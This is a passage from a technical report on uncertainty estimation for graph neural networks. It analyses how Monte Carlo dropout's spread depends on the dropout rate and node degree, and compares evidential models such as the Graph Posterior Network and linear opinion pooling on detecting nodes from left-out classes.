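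A higher dropout rate p increases the penalty, so training shrinks the weights or divides the score among more inputs. The spread of a retrained network can therefore grow more slowly than p/(1 − p), or even fall. With one input equal to 1 and a target t, the best weight is (1 − p)t and the variance is p(1 − p)t², which falls from 0.25t² at p = 0.5 to 0.16t² at p = 0.8.

### The effect of node degree

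A GCN also averages over neighbours. As in the earlier example, averaging d similar nodes leaves V unchanged if they share one mask, but divides it by d if each node has its own:

V = (1/d) · p/(1 − p) · Σₖ aₖ²

Here d includes the node itself. When the neighbours have unequal degrees, the sum of the squared mixing weights in Â replaces 1/d.

With separate masks, a node with d = 16 at p = 0.8 has the same variance as an isolated node at p = 0.2. A node with d = 100 would need a rate of 0.96 to match the variance of a node with d = 4 at p = 0.5, so no single rate suits both nodes.

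Some decline in variance with degree is reasonable, because neighbours can supply independent evidence about a node's class. But in this calculation the variance falls even though the neighbours are copies of one another and add no evidence. Anyone who uses separate masks can check whether the epistemic score mainly ranks nodes by degree.

### Why more labels may not reduce the spread

The training loss also explains why dropout's spread does not shrink as data accumulate, which was Osband's objection. Training averages the loss over the labelled examples, and each example contributes both an error term and a variance term. Adding more examples of the same kind does not change the balance between the two terms, so the best weights still give a non-zero spread. In a Bayesian posterior, by contrast, the influence of the prior falls as labels are added.

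Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's calculation. They considered a linear unit with K equal weights that learns to predict the average ȳ of a set of numbers. When K is large, the variance after training is about

p/(1 − p) · ȳ²/K

The dropout variance depends on the dropout rate, the width of the network and the size of the answer, but not on the number of labels or how noisy they are. The test used K = 500 and 3,200 labels with a mean of 10. For comparison, the last row of the table below gives the usual variance of a sample mean, which is the variance of the labels divided by 3,200.

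| | Predicted by the theory | Labels with standard deviation 1 | Labels with standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, p = 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| Dropout, p = 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |
| Variance of a sample mean | – | 0.0003 | 0.031 |

Increasing the standard deviation of the labels tenfold should increase the variance of the estimated mean a hundredfold, but the dropout variance rose by less than a third. Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled it.

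These experiments varied the rate and the noise but not the number of labels, so only the derivation supports the claim about the amount of data. Verdoja and Kyrki also trained larger, nonlinear networks, where the spread again depended on the rate, but not on the rate alone. One network, with a constant term (a bias) in its last layer, had to learn a constant function. Training set the weights to zero and stored the answer in the bias, so the spread vanished.

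In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove more generally that duplicating every training example doesn't change the distribution of a dropout network's outputs. They call the example somewhat contrived, and it assumes fixed weight decay. In the variational derivation, weight decay should fall in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. But reducing it doesn't help in the linear example, because less weight decay allows larger weights and so more spread.

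Duplicates also make no difference to an ordinary deep ensemble of GCNs trained on the average loss over the whole graph, so the result is not a reason to prefer ensembles. New labels are more informative than duplicates and may change which features the network relies on. Testing whether disagreement then falls requires retraining on growing graphs, since Meneghini and colleagues point out that OOD detection does not test this.

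### Learning the rate from data

One reply to Osband is to search for the rate that gives the highest likelihood on validation data, and to repeat the search whenever the amount of data changes. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, object that this takes too much compute for large networks. With five candidate rates per layer, a ten-layer network has nearly ten million combinations, but a two-layer GCN has only 25. One GCN took 47 seconds to train on CoraML in 2021. At that speed, trying all 25 would take about 20 minutes, so the objection hardly applies to small graphs.

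Their alternative is to learn each layer's rate by gradient descent together with the weights. The KL term in the variational objective then contributes an extra term to the loss for each layer:

−(K/N) · H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

K is the number of inputs to the layer and N is the number of labelled examples. The term is lowest at p = 0.5, so it pulls the rate towards 0.5, more strongly when the layer has more inputs and less strongly when there are more labelled examples. Fitting the labels usually favours a lower rate.

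Gradient descent also needs a loss that changes smoothly with p, but an ordinary mask jumps between 0 and 1. Concrete Dropout replaces it with

z̃ = sigmoid( (1/t) · [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))] )

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a small constant such as 0.1, and z̃ is the fraction of the input to remove. At p = 0.2, u = 0.5 gives a z̃ of almost exactly 0 and u = 0.9 gives 0.9997. Only values of u near 0.8 remove part of an input.

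The learned dropout rates behaved as intended. On simulated data, they fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell too. On images of handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers went to zero as the training set grew, while those in later layers changed little.

Learned dropout rates gave only small gains over a well-chosen fixed rate. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 67.4% with learned rates and 67.2% with a fixed rate of 0.2, though calibration also improved. On nine small regression datasets, learned rates gave a higher test likelihood on four and a lower one on five, even after a final adjustment of the noise level. Osband and colleagues add that Concrete Dropout improves the approximation in the limit of large data, but there is no guarantee of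 how fast it improves or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference.

A small citation graph is far from that limit. For the input features of Cora, K is 1,433 and N is 140. Moving p from 0 to 0.5 lowers the extra term by 1,433 × 0.693 / 140, or 7.1 nats per label, whereas giving all seven classes equal probability results in a loss of only 1.95 nats per label. At full strength, the objective would give a network with all its weights at zero and p = 0.5 a lower loss than any network with an input dropout rate below 0.2, however well the latter fitted the labels. Vocabulary size would therefore largely determine the learned rate. For a second layer with 64 hidden units, the same change in p lowers the term by only 0.32 nats per label, so the labels have more influence on that layer's rate.

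The pull towards 0.5 is even stronger if every edge has its own mask, because the objective then has one entropy term per edge. Hasanzadeh and colleagues note that this may be undesirable. Their Graph DropConnect gives the rate a prior distribution, which makes the terms for the masks cancel and leaves one term per layer. They compared learned and fixed rates in two-layer and four-layer GCNs. The table shows accuracy averaged over five runs.

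| Method | Cora, 2 layers | Cora, 4 layers | CiteSeer, 2 layers | CiteSeer, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, fixed rate | 81.0% | 78.2% | 70.4% | 64.4% |
| DropEdge, fixed rate | 78.4% | 73.4% | 70.5% | 57.1% |
| DropEdge, learned rates | 81.6% | 80.4% | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| Graph DropConnect, learned rates | 81.8% | 82.2% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

The two DropEdge rows give the cleanest comparison because both methods remove whole edges. Learning the rates raised accuracy by 7 and 11 percentage points with four layers, but by only 3 points and 1 point with two layers, the depth of most GCNs for these graphs. Accuracy measures only the rate's effect on training. In the paper's uncertainty comparison, the two networks differed both in what they dropped and in whether they learned the rate, so the comparison does not show that learned rates make disagreement more informative.

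### Rates in published graph experiments

Most graph studies use a fixed dropout rate. The last column shows the factor by which the rate multiplies the sum of squares in the variance formula.

| Study | Network and data | p | p/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Dropout GCN | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stadler and colleagues | GCN, most datasets | 0.8 | 4 |
| Stadler and colleagues | GCN, OGBN Arxiv | 0.5 | 1 |
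| Stadler and colleagues | GCN with DropEdge (features and edges) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stadler and colleagues | Graph Posterior Network, most datasets | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stadler and colleagues | Graph Posterior Network, OGBN Arxiv | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Vieira and colleagues | GCN, CiteSeer, Cora and PEMS | 0 | 0 |
| Vieira and colleagues | Tolokers2, Artnetviews and QM9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Vieira and colleagues | Chameleon | 0.3 | 0.43 |
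| Vieira and colleagues | MolHIV | 0.525 | 1.11 |

Vieira and colleagues studied ensembles and used dropout only in training, with a rate of zero for their CiteSeer and Cora networks. If Monte Carlo dropout were run on these networks at that rate, all passes would agree, so every node would have an epistemic score of zero and the AUROC would be 50% on any test. Their single GCN still reached 80.6% accuracy on Cora, compared with 81.0% for the two-layer dropout GCN of Hasanzadeh and colleagues. The two networks differed in other ways, including width, but evidently a GCN does not need dropout to classify Cora well.

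Stadler and colleagues used a much higher rate, p = 0.8, which keeps only about one unit in five on each pass. They varied six settings of their own model, Graph Posterior Network, but dropout was not one of them. Their results therefore describe Monte Carlo dropout at one rate per dataset, and a different rate might have made it a stronger or weaker baseline.

Researchers have examined this sensitivity more closely outside graphs. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports a search over dropout rates for image classifiers. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, a small network with p = 0.01 was 10.3 percentage points more accurate on training images than on test images. At p = 0.1 the gap was 1.4 points, and at p = 0.2 training accuracy was 7.7 points below test accuracy. The final choice was 0.1 for this network and 0.05 for a larger network on the much bigger ImageNet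 dataset, where even 0.1 performed badly.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found that the uncertainty estimates changed considerably with the dropout rate, training length and network size. A rate that works on one graph is therefore only a starting point for another. A useful experiment on GNNs would retrain the same GCN at several rates, with both shared and separate masks, and report accuracy, NLL and the epistemic AUROC for each.

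### Validation criteria

Accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the dropout rate because it depends only on which class has the highest average probability. With two classes, a node whose true class has an average probability of 0.51 at one rate and 0.95 at another is classified correctly at both. Disagreement between passes doesn't affect accuracy either, as long as their average favours the same class.

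NLL on the validation nodes is a better criterion for choosing the dropout rate than accuracy because it also depends on the predicted probabilities. It should be computed from probabilities averaged over S forward passes with dropout on, as the final predictions will be, rather than from one pass with dropout off.

But choosing the rate by NLL can also mislead when the GNN is under-confident. Averaging noisier passes tends to lower confidence further, so NLL may be lowest with very little dropout, even where disagreement between passes would be informative. Rescaling each network's scores by a fitted constant reduces this problem. One can fit the constant on half the validation nodes and compare the rates on the other half.

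Several dropout rates often have nearly the same NLL. If their accuracies are also similar, the AUROC of the epistemic score for detecting misclassified validation nodes can help choose between them, and it requires only ordinary labels. If the differences between rates are within the variation between training runs, reporting results for the whole range of rates is more informative than choosing one.

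### Tuning on unfamiliar nodes

Picking the dropout rate with the highest AUROC on the OOD test itself would make the reported AUROC too high, because the choice uses knowledge of which nodes are unfamiliar, which would not be available in deployment. The best rate for detecting OOD nodes might also differ from the best rate for classifying ordinary ones, although a user receives both kinds of node together.

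Stadler and colleagues raised this problem about a different parameter, which controls how closely the output of Zhao and colleagues' evidential model follows an estimate based on distances to labelled nodes. The original experiments used separate values for OOD detection and classification. Stadler and colleagues objected that this leaks information about the task, and used 0.001 for both. They found that accuracy on ordinary nodes was significantly higher with 0.001 than with 0.1, so a researcher who tunes this parameter for detection alone can make the classifier worse without noticing.

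A fairer method is to choose the rate using known classes as stand-ins for the left-out ones. In the CoraML test, the network trains on four classes and three are left out. One could temporarily remove the labels of one training class, measure how well the network detects that class's nodes at each dropout rate, and repeat this for the other training classes. The final network would train on all four classes at the rate that did best on average, so the three left-out classes would not affect the choice.

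Even then, the rate may not suit other kinds of unfamiliar node. In experiments on PubMed by Meneghini and colleagues, the epistemic score of an evidential network with dropout detected Gaussian noise perfectly but had an AUROC of only 28.8% for Bernoulli noise.

### Using a different rate at prediction time

People normally draw the prediction masks at the training rate, as *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does to separate real astronomical detections from artefacts. The variational argument requires this, because training fits the distribution q for one particular rate, and passes at another rate sample from a distribution that training did not fit.

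The code still allows a different prediction rate, however, and trying several takes no retraining. If the spread is small and every layer uses the same rate, changing the rate multiplies V by the same factor at every node. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, divides V by four. Mutual information falls by about the same factor at every node, so the ranking of the nodes and the AUROC hardly change. A new prediction rate can therefore correct the size of the disagreement, but not a poor ranking. At high rates the approximation fails because ReLU and softmax respond unevenly to large changes, and the ranking may change too.

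It is best to treat a separate prediction rate as a calibration setting, choose it on validation nodes and report it with the training rate. If a network was trained without dropout, like the Cora GCN of Vieira and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout produces disagreement only with a separate prediction rate. But such a network has not been trained with missing features, so accuracy may fall, and the disagreement measures how sensitive the predictions are to removing features at random. That may still help to rank nodes, but the Bayesian derivation gives no reason to expect it.

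## Evidential methods, which predict a distribution over class probabilities

An evidential network outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities, so one pass gives both a prediction and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, without comparing several predictions. The method requires a rule for how much evidence each node should have, and the models below differ mainly in that rule.

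### Evidence, vacuity and dissonance

The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. With C classes it has C positive parameters, α₁ to α_C, and its density at the class probabilities (p₁, …, p_C) is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) · p₂^(α₂ − 1) · … · p_C^(α_C − 1)

The predicted probability of class k is the mean, αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. For a given mean, the distribution becomes narrower as α₀ grows.

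The parameters behave like counts. With three classes and no observations, one can start from (1, 1, 1), which gives every set of class probabilities the same density. Under Bayes' rule, each observed label adds 1 to the parameter of its class, so 49 labels from each class give (50, 50, 50). The evidence for class k is the amount above the starting value, eₖ = αₖ − 1. A node has at most one known label, so an evidential network cannot obtain its evidence by counting and instead learns to output pseudo-counts, which play the same role.

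The parameters (1, 1, 1) and (50, 50, 50) both predict a probability of 1/3 for each class. The standard deviation of each probability is 0.24 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Vacuity expresses this difference as a single number:

vacuity = C/α₀

It is 3/3 = 1 for (1, 1, 1) and 3/150 = 0.02 for (50, 50, 50).

Dissonance measures conflict within the evidence. Zhao and colleagues take it from subjective logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain opinions. The belief in class k is bₖ = eₖ/α₀, so the beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. Then

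dissonance = Σᵢ bᵢ · [ Σⱼ bⱼ Bal(bᵢ, bⱼ) / Σⱼ bⱼ ], with j running over the classes other than i

Bal(bᵢ, bⱼ) = 1 − |bᵢ − bⱼ| / (bᵢ + bⱼ)

The balance, Bal, is 1 when two beliefs are equal and 0 when only one of them is zero. If only two classes have any evidence, dissonance is twice the smaller belief.

The entropy decomposition also applies to a Dirichlet distribution if we average over the whole distribution instead of over M predictions. The table gives the results in nats.

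| Parameters | Vacuity | Dissonance | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (50, 50, 50) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.099 | 1.092 | 0.007 |
| (100, 49, 1) | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.006 |
| (148, 1, 1) | 0.02 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.006 |

Total uncertainty is the same in the first two rows, so it cannot separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence. Zhao and colleagues argue that the aleatoric and epistemic parts cannot separate them either, because the aleatoric part is high and the epistemic part low in both cases. But the epistemic part is 40 times as large for (1, 1, 1), so ranking by it would easily separate the two. Vacuity is simpler, though, and depends only on the amount of evidence.

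### An evidential GCN

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced this kind of network for images in 2018, and Zhao and colleagues adapted it to a GCN as a baseline. Only the last step of the network changes. A function that cannot give negative values replaces softmax, so the class scores become evidence:

e = softplus( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ ), α = e + 1

Softplus is log(1 + exp(x)). Zhao and colleagues used ReLU in its place.

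Training minimises the expected squared error at the labelled nodes. Let yₖ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and let p̄ₖ = αₖ/α₀. The loss at one node is

Σₖ [ (yₖ − p̄ₖ)² + p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ)/(α₀ + 1) ]

The first term is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the class probability under the Dirichlet distribution.

This loss falls when evidence increases equally for every class, even though the extra evidence does not favour the true class. It is 0.667 + 0.167 = 0.833 for (1, 1, 1) and 0.667 + 0.004 = 0.671 for (50, 50, 50). The other common choice is the expected negative log-likelihood, ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y), where ψ is the digamma function and y the true class. It also falls, from 1.5 to 1.11.

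*Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024) cites a more general result by Bengs and colleagues that losses of this kind are lowest when the predicted distribution shrinks to a single point, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty. The loss also covers only labelled nodes, so it does not directly keep evidence low at unfamiliar ones. Later models therefore add terms to the loss, obtain the evidence differently, or both.

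### Evidence from nearby labels

Zhao and colleagues' main model adds a prior that depends on a node's distance from the labelled nodes. If d is the number of edges on the shortest path between an unlabelled node and a labelled one, the labelled node contributes

g(d) = exp(−d²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

to the unlabelled node's prior evidence for its class. With σ = 1, the value they used, the contribution is 0.24 at one step, 0.054 at two and 0.004 at three. Adding these contributions class by class, plus 1, gives the prior parameters α̂. If one node is at least as far as another from every labelled node, its prior vacuity is at least as high.

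The prior is weak. On Cora, which has seven classes, a paper next to one labelled paper and far from all the others has a prior vacuity of 7/7.24 = 0.97. The prior also ignores features, so a paper with meaningless text gets the same prior evidence as a normal paper in the same position.

The full training loss is

squared-error loss + λ₁ KL( Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α̂) ) + λ₂ KL( p̄ ‖ p̂ )

The second term pulls the predicted distribution towards the prior. In the third, p̂ is the output of a teacher network, an ordinary GCN that Zhao and colleagues train beforehand. This term keeps the model's class probabilities close to the teacher's, and its weight λ₂ rises from near 0 to 1 over the first 200 training steps. Zhao and colleagues use the teacher to improve classification and the kernel prior to improve the uncertainty estimates.

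The model also uses Monte Carlo dropout, with 100 passes, so it is a hybrid of the two approaches. The dropout rate is 0.5 on the citation networks and 0.1 or 0.2 on the other three graphs. Vacuity and dissonance are computed from the predicted evidence, but the epistemic score measures disagreement between dropout passes, so a low epistemic score partly reflects dropout.

Zhao and colleagues prove that vacuity always exceeds epistemic uncertainty and suggest that this may be why the epistemic score is worse at detecting unfamiliar nodes. But the proof concerns the mutual information within a single Dirichlet distribution, not disagreement between dropout passes. Even if one score is always smaller than another, it may rank the nodes equally well.

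### The Graph Posterior Network

The Graph Posterior Network of Stadler and colleagues computes evidence from the density of the data instead of taking it from a network's last layer. It works in four steps.

1. An encoder, which is an ordinary neural network that does not use the edges, turns each node's features into a short vector z.
2. For each class, a normalising flow estimates the probability density of that class at z. (A normalising flow is a flexible density built from a chain of invertible functions.) The density times a fixed budget gives the node's pseudo-count for the class. Far from the training data all the densities are low, and so is the evidence.
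3. Personalised PageRank spreads the pseudo-counts over the graph.
4. Adding 1 to each class's pseudo-count gives the Dirichlet parameters.

Personalised PageRank describes a random walk that starts at a node. At each step the walk returns to its start with probability ε and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. The weight of node u for node v is the share of time that a walk from v spends at u, so the weights for each node sum to 1 and nearby nodes usually count most. In practice, one repeats the update

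β ← (1 − ε) P β + ε β_own

where β_own holds the pseudo-counts from each node's own features, and P averages over neighbours.

In a graph of two linked papers, A and B, with two classes and ε = 0.1, each paper's own evidence has a weight of 0.526 and the other paper's has a weight of 0.474. If A has unusual features and no evidence, and B has 40 units of evidence for the first class, A ends up with 18.9 units and B with 21.1. A's vacuity therefore falls from 1 to 0.10, while B's rises from 0.05 to 0.09.

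The loss at a labelled node is the expected negative log-likelihood minus λ times the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution:

ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) − λ H( Dir(α) )

The entropy term favours wide distributions and so limits the evidence. Training adjusts the encoder and the densities together.

Stadler and colleagues designed the model to satisfy three axioms about uncertainty in homophilic graphs:

1. Without neighbours, a prediction depends only on the node's own features, and uncertainty is higher when they differ more from the training features.
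2. If a node's own features make it epistemically more certain, its neighbours become more certain too.
3. A node has higher aleatoric uncertainty if its neighbours' own predictions are aleatorically uncertain or conflict with one another.

The proof that the model satisfies these axioms holds for particular definitions of the terms. Epistemic uncertainty is defined as minus the total evidence, and aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the mean prediction. In this report that entropy is called total uncertainty, so the meaning of "aleatoric" often needs checking in this literature.

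The proof of the first axiom shows only that the evidence almost always approaches zero as one multiplies a node's features by ever larger numbers. Stadler and colleagues state that it guarantees nothing about unfamiliar nodes close to the training data. In a citation graph, a paper from a neighbouring field is usually such a node.

### Scores with and without network effects

Because the encoder ignores edges, the model has two epistemic scores for each node. The score without network effects uses the pseudo-counts before PageRank spreads them, and the score with network effects uses them after. In the two-paper example, A's own features provide no evidence, but its neighbour makes its class fairly clear. The first score would mark A as unusual, and the second would show that the prediction is still usable.

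On CoraML, the papers with the least evidence from their own features included several whose "abstract" was only a report number, a date or a quotation. When the score included network effects, 78 of the 100 most uncertain papers lay outside the largest connected part of the graph. The feature-only score is therefore better suited to finding corrupted features, and the score with network effects to finding unfamiliar classes whose members link to one another. A GCN mixes neighbours' features from its first layer, so it has no comparable feature-only score.

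### Features that the encoder discards

The density can only detect differences that the encoder preserves. Hart, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization*, give an example in which the known classes are papers on support vector machines and papers on neural networks, and the unfamiliar class is papers on reinforcement learning. Words such as "actor critic" would identify the unfamiliar papers but do not help to separate the known classes, so training does not push the encoder to preserve them. The unfamiliar papers can then land in a dense region, where the model assigns them plenty of evidence.

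Spreading the evidence does not necessarily help. Hart and colleagues consider unfamiliar nodes that have features like those of one known class and link only to that class and one another. They prove that the likelihood part of the loss can reach its minimum while these nodes have arbitrarily large evidence and the classifier is still perfectly accurate on the known classes. Their analysis leaves out the entropy term, and they acknowledge that a large λ could change some of the results.

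They propose adding one of two penalties, each summed over the edges. The first is the squared distance between linked nodes' encoded features:

Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

The second penalty is the KL divergence between linked nodes' feature-based Dirichlet distributions, taken in both directions. Unlike the original loss, both penalties directly involve unlabelled nodes. Under homophily, they tend to keep nodes of an unfamiliar class close together in the encoded space.

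But the two penalties can keep nodes together without keeping an unfamiliar class away from the known ones. Both penalties are zero if the encoder maps every node to the same point. The classification loss prevents this for the known classes, but the encoder could still map an unfamiliar class onto one of them. Hart and colleagues call the remedy heuristic, which seems right.

### Do conflicting neighbours mean aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty?

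Suppose that A's features provide 40 units of evidence for the first class and B's provide 40 units for the second. The Graph Posterior Network adds the weighted pseudo-counts, which gives A the parameters (22.1, 19.9). The total evidence is unchanged, so vacuity stays at 0.05, but the prediction is now close to even. The conflict therefore appears as aleatoric uncertainty, in line with the third axiom.

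Damke and Hüllermeier object that this assumes more data could not resolve the conflict. They consider how a node's neighbourhood changes as the graph grows. In a molecule or a grid of pixels, the number of neighbours stays bounded, so a larger graph does not add neighbours that could resolve the conflict. In the Barabási–Albert model, a standard model of citation and social networks, a node's expected number of neighbours doubles each time the graph quadruples in size. If the graph is homophilic, most of the new neighbours should share the node's class and eventually outweigh the conflicting one. The uncertainty is then reducible, and therefore epistemic.

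Their alternative, LOP-GPN, uses linear opinion pooling, which takes a weighted average of the nodes' Dirichlet densities with the same PageRank weights. For A, the result is a mixture with two peaks, one near each class. The aleatoric uncertainty of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' aleatoric uncertainties, so conflict between the components does not raise it.

| Distribution for A | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
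|---|---|---|---|
| From A's own features | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Graph Posterior Network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Linear opinion pooling | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Linear pooling treats the neighbours rather like members of an ensemble, whose disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty. The table also shows that the dispute is partly about definitions. Stadler and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the mean prediction, which conflict between neighbours raises to 0.69 in both models.

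The growth argument is incomplete, because new neighbours resolve a conflict only if they mostly favour one class. A paper on the border between two fields may keep attracting citations from both, in which case its uncertainty is aleatoric however large the graph becomes. An even split among 200 neighbours suggests this kind of real ambiguity, but a disagreement between two is weak evidence either way. Neither model distinguishes these situations. PageRank weights sum to 1, so two neighbours and 200 produce the same pooled distribution if the neighbours' own evidence is the same.

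Linear pooling also has practical drawbacks. The entropy of a mixture has no simple formula, so training minimises an upper bound on the loss. The model needs the PageRank weights themselves, and on large graphs it has to move very small weights back to the node they came from. A conflict between confident neighbours can also have a higher epistemic score than complete ignorance. In the example it is 0.59, compared with 0.19 for the parameters (1, 1). Damke and Hüllermeier note this and suspect that it explains why some of the model's predictions with the lowest epistemic scores were wrong.

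*CUQ-GNN* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2024) learns how to combine neighbours' information instead of using a fixed rule. Damke and Hüllermeier argue that it is hard to know in advance which kind of growth a graph follows, and that different regions of one graph may follow different kinds. Their model runs a GNN first and estimates the class densities from its output. When neighbours' information conflicts, the model can produce either an even prediction with much evidence or little evidence for any class.

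The drawback of this flexibility is that the model has no guarantees about its uncertainty and provides no uncertainty score that excludes network effects. It can in principle avoid the homophily assumption, but only with a suitable GNN, and the three versions that Damke and Hüllermeier tested all use layers that assume homophily.

*Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same evidence layer to the features after each round of propagation, producing separate evidence each time, and then fuses the resulting opinions. This can reveal conflicts between the evidence from near and distant neighbourhoods before the model combines it.

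### Adding evidence to a trained network

All the models so far need training from scratch. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, leave a trained GNN as it is and attach a probe, a small two-layer network that reads the GNN's hidden representation of each node. The probe predicts only the total evidence, e. The class probabilities p̃ come from the GNN, and the Dirichlet parameters are

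α = (C + e) · p̃

If p̃ is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and e is 27, the parameters are (21, 6, 3) and the vacuity is 3/30 = 0.1. If e is 0, they are (2.1, 0.6, 0.3) and the vacuity is 1. The predicted probabilities are the same in both cases, so the probe cannot make the classifier less accurate.

The expected negative log-likelihood alone is not enough to train the probe. With p̃ fixed, more evidence lowers this loss at every labelled node, even one that the GNN misclassifies. Yu and colleagues show that a probe can approach the lowest possible loss by giving every node the same amount of evidence and increasing that amount without limit, so its vacuity cannot be used to rank the nodes.

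They add two terms. The first makes a hidden layer of the probe, with one unit per class, match the Dirichlet parameters, so that it keeps information about the classes. The second uses the GNN's confidence r, its highest class probability, as a rough sign that a node is familiar. With the settings in the paper, it equals

(100 − e)² + ((1 − r)/r) · e²

for e between 0 and 100. A little calculus shows that this is lowest at e = 100r. On its own, then, the second term would make vacuity a restatement of softmax confidence, and a confidently misclassified node from an unfamiliar class would get ample evidence. Any further information has to come from the other terms and the hidden representation.

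Yu and colleagues also try spreading vacuity or evidence along the edges afterwards, which brings back the assumption that neighbours should be similarly uncertain. They note that an exponential output can make the evidence explode in some training runs, as happened on PubMed, so softplus may be the safer choice.

### What the single pass requires

Most of these models need one training run and one forward pass, though Zhao and colleagues' dropout hybrid is the main exception. Probes take the least extra computation. On OGBN Arxiv, Yu and colleagues trained a GCN in 1,118 seconds and the basic probe that relies on it in another 80 seconds, while an ensemble of GCNs took 9,844 seconds. A single pass also avoids the random error of estimating disagreement from only five or ten predictions.

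The kernel prior and the density models have another advantage over dropout and ensembles because their uncertainty estimates account for distance from the training data. Even when all members of an ensemble make the same confident prediction for a node unlike the training data, a density model can still assign that node little evidence, as long as the encoder preserves the difference.

The largest assumption behind these advantages is homophily, meaning that a node's neighbours tend to share its class. Spreading evidence makes sense when this holds, and Hart and colleagues expect their penalties to work less well when it does not. Fuchsgruber and colleagues estimate density without explicitly assuming homophily. On heterophilic graphs, each layer of a GNN can hold different information about a node, so they fit one density jointly to the representations from all layers of a trained network.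 This provides only a density score, not a Dirichlet distribution.

The choice of prior also affects confidence. If each class starts with a pseudo-count of 1, three units of evidence for one class give it a probability of 67% when there are three classes, 40% when there are seven, and 9% when there are 40, as on OGBN Arxiv. The same evidence produces lower confidence on graphs with more classes because the prior adds a pseudo-count for each class.

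Finally, evidential methods require choosing a weight for the regularisation term, and Meneghini and colleagues show that such settings largely control the reported epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary labels give only indirect guidance, since a classifier can be equally accurate with ten units of evidence or a thousand. Yu and colleagues tuned their weights on one OOD test before applying them to the others. Hart and colleagues chose theirs by the cross-entropy on validation nodes, which requires no OOD examples and is therefore a fairer basis for comparison with dropout or ensembles.

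## How the baselines compare with evidential methods

Evidential methods usually beat dropout and ensembles at detecting nodes from left-out classes. They do about as well as a single GCN at detecting misclassified nodes. Much of their lead on left-out classes comes from information about the surrounding graph, which researchers could also add to the baselines' scores.

### An early comparison without ensembles

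In 2020, Zhao and colleagues compared their evidential model with an ordinary GCN, a dropout GCN and a plain evidential GCN on six graphs. Three are citation networks, two link products that Amazon customers buy together, and one links physicists who have co-written papers. On Cora, the models trained on 20 labels from each of four classes, and the three classes left out of training supplied 38% of the 1,000 test nodes. The table shows the AUROC for detecting nodes from left-out classes.

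| Graph | GCN, total | Dropout, aleatoric | Dropout, epistemic | Evidential GCN, vacuity | Full model, vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.7% | 81.9% | 70.5% | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| CiteSeer | 70.8% | 72.3% | 61.4% | 78.4% | 84.8% |
| PubMed | 68.3% | 68.7% | 60.8% | 71.5% | 74.6% |
| Amazon Photos | 84.4% | 84.5% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 93.4% |
| Amazon Computers | 74.0% | 74.4% | 70.5% | 53.2% | 82.3% |
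| Coauthor Physics | 89.1% | 89.2% | 78.4% | 88.2% | 91.3% |

The full model did best on every graph, but the evidential output layer alone does not explain this. The plain evidential GCN did better than dropout on the citation networks but worse on the other three graphs, trailing by 21 points on each of the Amazon networks.

The model's lead there came from its kernel prior, which assigns more evidence to nodes near labelled ones. With only the prior removed, vacuity reached an AUROC of just 64.0% on Amazon Photos and 53.7% on Amazon Computers. The prior also raised the AUROC of total uncertainty on Amazon Photos from 79.8% to 91.4%, because nodes with little evidence get more even class probabilities. The model would therefore keep most of its lead over dropout on that graph if it used total uncertainty instead of vacuity.

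Distance from labelled nodes is a strong indicator of a left-out class in this test. When all labels of a class are removed from a homophilic graph, the nodes of that class have few labelled nodes nearby, so a distance-based score is high for them almost by construction. Stadler and colleagues report strong results on left-out classes even for label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, has no trained parameters and ignores node features. A distance-based score would also wrongly flag papers from known classes in a region where none are labelled.

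The figures for the plain evidential GCN may also be less reliable than they look. The ablation by Zhao and colleagues includes a GCN with an evidence output and no dropout, prior or teacher, which appears to be the same design. The two have identical scores for misclassification on Cora, but for left-out classes, vacuity has an AUROC of 75.0% in the ablation and 84.5% in the main comparison. If the lower figure is right, the evidential GCN also scored below an ordinary GCN on Cora.

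Dropout added little to the ordinary GCN. Its aleatoric score beat the GCN's total uncertainty by 0.1 to 1.5 points, although dropout used 100 forward passes instead of one.

### Left-out classes with an ensemble

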